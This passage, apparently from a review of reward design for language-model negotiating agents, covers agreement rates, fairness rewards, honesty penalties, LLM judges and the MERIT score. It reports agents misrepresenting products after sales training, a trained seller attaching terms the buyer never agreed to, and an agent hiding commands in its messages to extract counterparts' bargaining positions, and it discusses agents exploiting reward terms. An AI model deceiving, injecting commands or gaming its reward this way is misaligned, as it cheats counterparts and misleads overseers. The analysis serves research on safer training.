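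The effect of a length penalty also depends on whether the agent can leave without losing reward. An agent that gets 0 for walking away should leave hopeless talks sooner. An agent that loses 0.3 for failing to agree has more reason to accept a poor deal. Rewarding longer negotiations, as He et al. did, gives an agent a reason to delay a deal that both sides already want.

A sensible penalty would reflect the burden a round places on the principal and perhaps the counterpart. A person's time is worth more than a language model's, so a penalty chosen for talks between two models is probably too low for talks with people.

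### Fewer meetings, but better ones

SocialRL, the training method in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, produced a scheduling agent that reached agreement less often but served its principal better. The agent arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times. Among the slots when both are free, it earns 1 for the one its principal likes best, 0 for the one its principal likes least, and a value in between for the others. It also earns 0 if it fails to arrange a meeting.

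| Outcome | Before calendar training | After calendar training |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting arranged | 92% | 74% |
| Principal's best slot | 16% | 38% |
| Reward of 0 | 63% | 35% |
| Meeting in the principal's worst slot (calculated) | 55% | 9% |

The last row is the negotiations with a reward of 0 minus those without a meeting. Nearly all of the decline in meetings came from the agent no longer accepting the worst slot, and meetings with some value to the principal rose from 37% to 65% of negotiations. The "before" column uses a model trained to haggle over prices in place of the untrained model. It was slightly worse at scheduling than the untrained model, so the table may overstate the improvement a little.

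Under this reward, the worst agreement and no agreement both earn 0, which is the feature Bergemann and colleagues blame for their sellers' mistakes. Yet here training made the agent more selective, probably because a better slot was always available. Since refusing the worst slot loses nothing, any chance of a better one is a reason to refuse. A seller facing a buyer who can't afford the item has no better deal to hold out for, so the reward favors neither accepting nor refusing.

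Whether the agent became too selective depends on how much the user needs the meeting. Someone who has to see a client this week might accept any slot. If a missed meeting earned a reward of −0.3, the agent should refuse the worst slot only when it had more than a 23% chance of getting the best one.

SocialRL's reward for DealOrNoDeal shows that a developer can also make an agent bolder while leaving no deal at 0. It measures the agent's score against a reference point, the most that the agent could get from a Pareto-optimal deal in which neither side would rather have the other's items. If z is the agent's score and m the reference point, both divided by 10, the reward is

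r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This gives an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is steepest at the reference point. In the example with the book, the hat and the three balls, the agent's reference point is the full 10 points of deal A. Deal A gets a reward of 1, and deal B, worth 6 points, gets only 0.23. An agent that is sure of deal B should hold out for deal A if its chance of getting deal A is above 23%. With plain points, the threshold was 60%. The curve rewards a mediocre deal only slightly more than no deal, which is useful if a developer's model gives in too easily.

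### When is a high agreement rate a good sign?

Agreement rates are no longer very useful for comparing the best models. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated counterpart whose private limit the researchers knew. The leading models closed almost every deal they should have, but they differed in how much of the surplus they got.

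Zhang and colleagues, like Bergemann and colleagues, separately report the deals agents make when no profitable price exists. When one does exist and failing to reach a deal is worth 0, an agent's average utility is its agreement rate multiplied by its average utility per deal. A higher agreement rate is therefore an improvement only if the terms don't worsen too much. An agent that goes from closing 80% of its negotiations to closing all of them raises its average utility if its average gain per deal falls by less than a fifth. If the gain falls by more, the agent has capitulated. The gain should be measured relative to what the principal would get without a deal, so a principal with a good alternative should value a high agreement rate less.

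An average can still hide deals that the agent should have refused. With SocialRL, failures on DealOrNoDeal fell from 4.5% to 0.5%, but negotiations with a reward of 0 fell only from 4.7% to 2.5%. Deals that gave the agent nothing therefore rose from about 0.2% of negotiations to 2.0%, and this rise accounts for nearly half of the increase in agreement.

Sometimes the counterpart is the one that accepts a bad deal. When o3 was the buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament and no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. o3 never sold at a loss when the buyer was also o3. The loss-making sales benefited o3's principal, but the sellers' principals would have been better off with no deal.

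## What should an agent that bargains with people be rewarded for?

The price of a deal is a convenient reward because a program can calculate it exactly. But people also care about how they reached the deal, including whether the other side lied or pressured them, and about whether they could do business together again. The people an agent represents also want different things. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) gives the example of agents that negotiate salaries. A mother who can barely live on her wage might want an agent that won't compromise, while someone joining a company might care more about starting on good terms. Rewarding both agents for the salary alone would train them to behave the same way.

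Developers have three broad options. They can reward the agent only for its principal's utility and concentrate on making the training realistic. They can also reward it for the counterpart's payoff. Or they can reward it for the principal's utility but limit what it may do to raise that utility.

### A buyer who overestimates the price

Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle. The owner already has an offer of $200, and similar bicycles sell nearby for $250. A buyer who wrongly believes that they cost $500 offers $400. Here is how four rewards would score three possible prices, in dollars:

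| Reward | Sale at $225 | Sale at $350 | Sale at $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain | 25 | 150 | 200 |
| Joint gain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smaller gain, if the bicycle is worth $250 to the buyer | 25 | −100 | −150 |
| Smaller gain, if the bicycle is worth $500 to the buyer | 25 | 150 | 100 |

An agent that serves only its principal takes the $400. People hire negotiators to take their side, and the buyer is free to look up prices or send an agent too. If the agent settles for $225 to be fair, it gives away $175 of the owner's money without asking. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is close to this view and counts excessive politeness and "artificial empathy" among the biases that training should correct.

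Supporters of this view can add that mistreating people often hurts the principal too. If the buyer returns the bicycle or leaves a bad review, a properly measured utility includes the resulting loss. If charging $400 is expected to lose the owner more than $175 in this way, the owner is better off selling at $225. This is a good reason to measure utility properly, but doing so doesn't protect a buyer who never finds out they were mistreated.

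More realistic training partners might not protect this buyer either. Partners who check prices and leave when overcharged will teach the agent not to overcharge people who do the same. But if some partners don't check, the agent gains by working out which ones. The seller trained by Liu and colleagues learned to probe buyers to find the more profitable ones, and a buyer who is wrong about the price is very profitable.

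Including the counterpart's payoff in the reward is meant to protect people without requiring the developer to list every trick in advance. This matters most when a company's agent bargains with thousands of customers who know less than it does. But as in CraigslistBargain, the joint reward is the same at every price, so it doesn't protect the buyer from overpaying. It does help when the sale itself is a mistake. If the bicycle is the wrong size and worth only $150 to the buyer but $200 to the seller, selling it loses $50 in total, so the agent should refuse at any price.

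Rewarding the smaller of the two sides' gains lowers the price to $225 if the program uses what similar bicycles really cost. If it uses what this buyer is willing to pay, the best price becomes $350, which is $100 more than the buyer would pay elsewhere. The gains would appear evenly divided only because the calculation relied on the buyer's mistake.

Under limits on conduct, the agent still bargains for its owner but can't use some ways of getting a better price. These limits are also often easier to check than the buyer's payoff. The training program has access to the agent's own price limit, so it needs no information about the other side to detect a false final offer.

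How much a limit protects the buyer depends on what it requires. If the agent only has to avoid false statements, it can say nothing and take the $400. If it also has to correct mistakes about the product, it must speak up when the buyer thinks the bicycle is a newer model, but perhaps not when the buyer only has the price wrong. A duty to correct mistakes about the price would lower the price to $250 or less, costing the owner at least $150. Developers aren't entirely free to choose the limit, because US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, as El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain*.

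A penalty for lying must be large enough that the agent earns more on average by being honest. Suppose the buyer asks what such bicycles usually cost. An honest answer leads to a sale at $225 and a gain of $25, while answering "about $500" leads to a sale at $400 and a gain of $200. If a monitor catches half of all lies, lying still earns more on average unless the penalty is above $350. The developer could instead cancel the whole reward whenever the monitor catches a lie, but the monitor would have to catch more than 87.5% of lies.

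### What the agent can't see

Like Shea and Yu's seller, a fair agent has to estimate the surplus when it bargains with real customers, who can mislead it. Suppose a better-informed buyer would pay $250 for the bicycle but claims to have only $210. An agent aiming for an even split will ask for $205 instead of $225. Each dollar the buyer takes off their stated limit lowers the price by 50 cents. If the simulated buyers in training always tell the truth, the agent cannot learn from them that real buyers might lie.

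A reward given at the end of one negotiation also leaves out the effect on later ones. Suppose the seller is a shop that makes $25 on a fair sale, and a customer who discovers an overcharge never returns. Charging that customer the extra $175 loses the shop money if they would otherwise have come back more than seven times. An agent can't learn this if every training dialogue is with a stranger and ends with the deal. The developer could subtract an estimate of lost sales from the reward, or let simulated customers come back and remember how the agent treated them.

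Asking customers to rate the agent right after the deal wouldn't solve the problem. A buyer who expected to pay $500 and paid $400 would probably be delighted. A rating collected a month later would be more informative, but the developer would have to wait for it, and many customers wouldn't reply.

### Does training for sales teach models to lie?

The evidence on this is weaker than the headline figures suggest. El and Zou trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. A model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the winning pitches, and the other also had it predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

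GPT-4o then checked the pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation:

| Model | Training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

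In one example, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention.

In El and Zou's sales results, the version of the training with a 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. Their summary pairs that gain, given as 6.3%, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which comes from a different version.

The changes are also very small in absolute terms. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, misleading pitches rose at most from about 23 to 27 for Llama and from about 9 to 15 for Qwen. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its sales barely improved, which makes it less likely that lying won customers over.

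The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But a sales pitch is a single message, while a negotiation gives the agent many more chances to mislead someone and the other side more chances to ask questions.

More worryingly, Tabacof and Joglekar's training program let the seller attach extra terms when it accepted an offer, and closed the deal on those terms even if the buyer had never agreed to them. The 2.3B seller trained with the largest steps added terms in 56% of the deals it closed by accepting an offer, compared with at most 5% for the untrained models. The program that tested the sellers ignored these additions, so they didn't raise the seller's test scores. This seller's messages were also badly garbled, so some of the extra terms may have been formatting errors. Even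 so, the training program rewarded something that a real customer would consider cheating.

### Does it pay to be warm?

If friendliness helps close deals, an agent might learn it from an own-utility reward. The largest relevant experiment is a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini without further training. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair, a lease and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance.

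The figures below come from putting warmth scores of 0 and 100 into the equations that Vaccaro and colleagues fitted to the results, with dominance set to 0:

| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals over the chair | 55% | 73% |
| Deals over the lease or job | 57% | 73% |
| Agent's points over the lease or job, all negotiations | 1,199 | 1,458 |
| Agent's points over the lease or job, deals only | 1,804 | 1,744 |
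| Counterpart's rating over the lease or job, all negotiations | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Counterpart's rating over the lease or job, deals only | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In the lease and job negotiations, the warmest agents gave up about 3% of their points per deal but earned about 22% more overall because they reached deals more often. This also accounted for almost all of the higher ratings they received from counterparts. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no detectable effect on ratings. In the chair negotiations, warmth had no clear effect on earnings.

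These results don't prove that warmth caused the extra deals, because warmth wasn't randomly assigned and cold instructions may have been worse in other ways. For example, the full text of one entry that scored 0 for warmth was "Be the worst negotiator possible". Warmth also explained less than 1% of the variation in points.

A warm agent is also not necessarily honest or generous. An entry that scored 95 included instructions for the agent to thank the other side constantly and act selfless while trying to get a table for free. Adding a bonus for warmth to the reward could produce an agent like that.

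The agent that claimed the most value made other agents reveal their bargaining positions by hiding commands in its messages. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% of the competition. Rewarding an agent for its own utility would reinforce this tactic if its training partner followed the commands, even though a person wouldn't.

An agent could do well for itself while treating the other side well. The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully for each negotiation by working out its priorities and what the other side might want. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' ratings.

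Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, 1,550 times in total. People's ratings correlated moderately with those of the AI counterparts (0.54), so AI ratings may be a rough guide to how people would react. But each negotiation was a single encounter, so the results can't show whether warmth helps when the parties meet again. The agents also followed instructions, and agents trained by reinforcement learning might behave quite differently.

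### Rewards with more parts

One way to include more of what people want is to add terms to the reward. Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues (2023), in *INA*, trained a GPT-2 model to sell electronics in bundles. It could add or remove accessories as well as change the price. Its reward was a weighted sum of four terms:

- Consistency is the probability that a classifier assigns to the move the agent meant to make, given the message it wrote.
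- Price is the final price divided by the seller's opening price.
- Strategy is eˣ if the seller accepts the customer's offer and −eˣ if it rejects it. Here x is how far the offer exceeds the seller's minimum, as a fraction of that minimum. If the offer is below the minimum, the term is 0.
- Variety is 1 minus the average similarity between a message and earlier messages that made the same move.

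The strategy term had a weight of 0.3 and the others 0.2 each. Ahmad and colleagues wanted it to favor deals that are good for both sides, but it doesn't measure the customer's gain. In the bicycle example, where the seller's minimum is $200, accepting $250 scores about 1.3 and accepting $400 scores about 2.7, so the term rewards the seller for charging the buyer more. It also gives 0 for both accepting and rejecting an offer below the minimum, so it doesn't teach the seller to refuse one.

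An agent could also exploit the other reward terms. It could earn points for variety by rewording the same demand, and points for consistency by using stock phrases that the classifier recognises.

Three evaluators talked to each version of the system 15 times. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated the fairness of its outcomes 1.8 for the full version, 1.6 without the strategy term and 1.4 without the price term. Three people's ratings can't establish that rewarding a seller for higher prices makes its deals fairer, which would be an odd result. Some of the published averages for weaker systems are below 1, which shouldn't be possible on this scale.

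### Letting a language model judge

A developer may find it easier to recognise a good negotiating style than to write a formula for it. Kwon, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3 three example negotiations from DealOrNoDeal, each with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had shown the desired style and a short explanation. During training, GPT-3 labelled each new negotiation in the same way, and the agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

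To test the method, the researchers wrote exact definitions of four styles but didn't show them to GPT-3. These are the results against the simulated partner:

| Style | Definition | Agent's lead in points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | Scores less than the partner | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | Scores more than the partner | 2.92 | 88% |
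| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 82% |

GPT-3's verdicts matched the definitions 90% of the time. A small model trained on the same three examples matched them 50% of the time and needed hundreds more examples to do as well as GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts showed the right style in 80% of negotiations, compared with 84% for agents trained directly on the definitions, so they don't seem to have exploited GPT-3's mistakes much.

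The definitions would be easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for versatility could just change its proposal by one ball each time. An agent rewarded for competitiveness gets the full reward for winning by 4 points to 3 and nothing for a deal worth 8 points to each side. A judge that gives only a yes or a no rewards two acceptable deals equally, even if one is much better.

In a small trial, ten people each chose a negotiating style and picked their own examples of it. Four chose styles such as polite or considerate, four chose styles such as stubborn or ambitious, and two chose versatile. They rated how well the resulting agent matched their style at 3.72 out of 5, against 1.56 for an agent trained with the verdicts reversed. This shows that the method can follow different people's wishes, although an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

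An agent trained this way will also learn only what its examples cover. An owner who wants the agent to sell bicycles considerately may not think to include an example of a buyer who has the price wrong. Even if they do, the examples reflect what the owner considers acceptable, without any input from the buyer.

### Fitting a score to people's preferences

Developers can also ask people which negotiations they prefer and fit a formula to the answers. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had 180 paid online workers compare pairs of dialogues from the buyer's point of view. The resulting score is

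MERIT = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × match

- Surplus is the share of the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's cost that the buyer keeps.
- Discount is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, as a share of the gap between that price and the seller's cost.
- Match is how similar the purchased item's description is to the one the buyer wanted, with 1 for the right item.

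A failed negotiation scores 0. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Oh and colleagues either put the MERIT formula in the buyer's instructions or trained a model to imitate the dialogues that people preferred, but they didn't use MERIT as a reward for reinforcement learning. When there were several products to choose from, imitation raised the average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 0.99 to 1.46. Most of the gain came from closing more negotiations, 93% instead of 65%. The average score per deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57.

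Using MERIT as the reward would push an agent towards agreement. When there is only one product, the match is always 1, and the other two terms fall steadily as the price rises. MERIT then ranks prices exactly as profit does, but adds a bonus of 1.10 for any deal. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller opens at $550 and the buyer's limit is $500. Buying at $500 scores 1.40, even though the buyer gains nothing, and buying at $450 scores 2.20. Under MERIT, a buyer who is sure of a deal at $500 should hold out for $450 only if the chance of success is above 64%, whereas any chance would be enough if the reward were profit alone.

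The discount term would also reward an agent for choosing sellers with inflated opening prices. If the seller in this example opened at $1,000, buying the camera for the same $450 would score 2.42 instead of 2.20. The match term also gives poor matches too much credit, because every product in the dataset scores at least 0.56, including a sparkling wine bought in place of the premium wine the buyer wanted.

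MERIT has no term for honesty, and most of the test scenarios allow both sides to deceive each other. Oh and colleagues warn that tuning agents for success under these rules could teach them to lie. They report that allowing deception raised buyers' scores by an average of 0.10 and deal rates by 10.6 percentage points, but their comparison appears to include multi-product scenarios, where agreement is easier. In single-product scenarios alone, scores rose by 0.07 and deal rates hardly changed (78.4% without deception, 78.6% with it), so there is little evidence that lying helped.

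The bigger problem is that the workers judged each dialogue only as the buyer, so they had no reason to mark down a tactic that hurt the seller. Having a second group judge the same dialogues from the seller's side would show which of the tactics buyers prefer are also acceptable to sellers.
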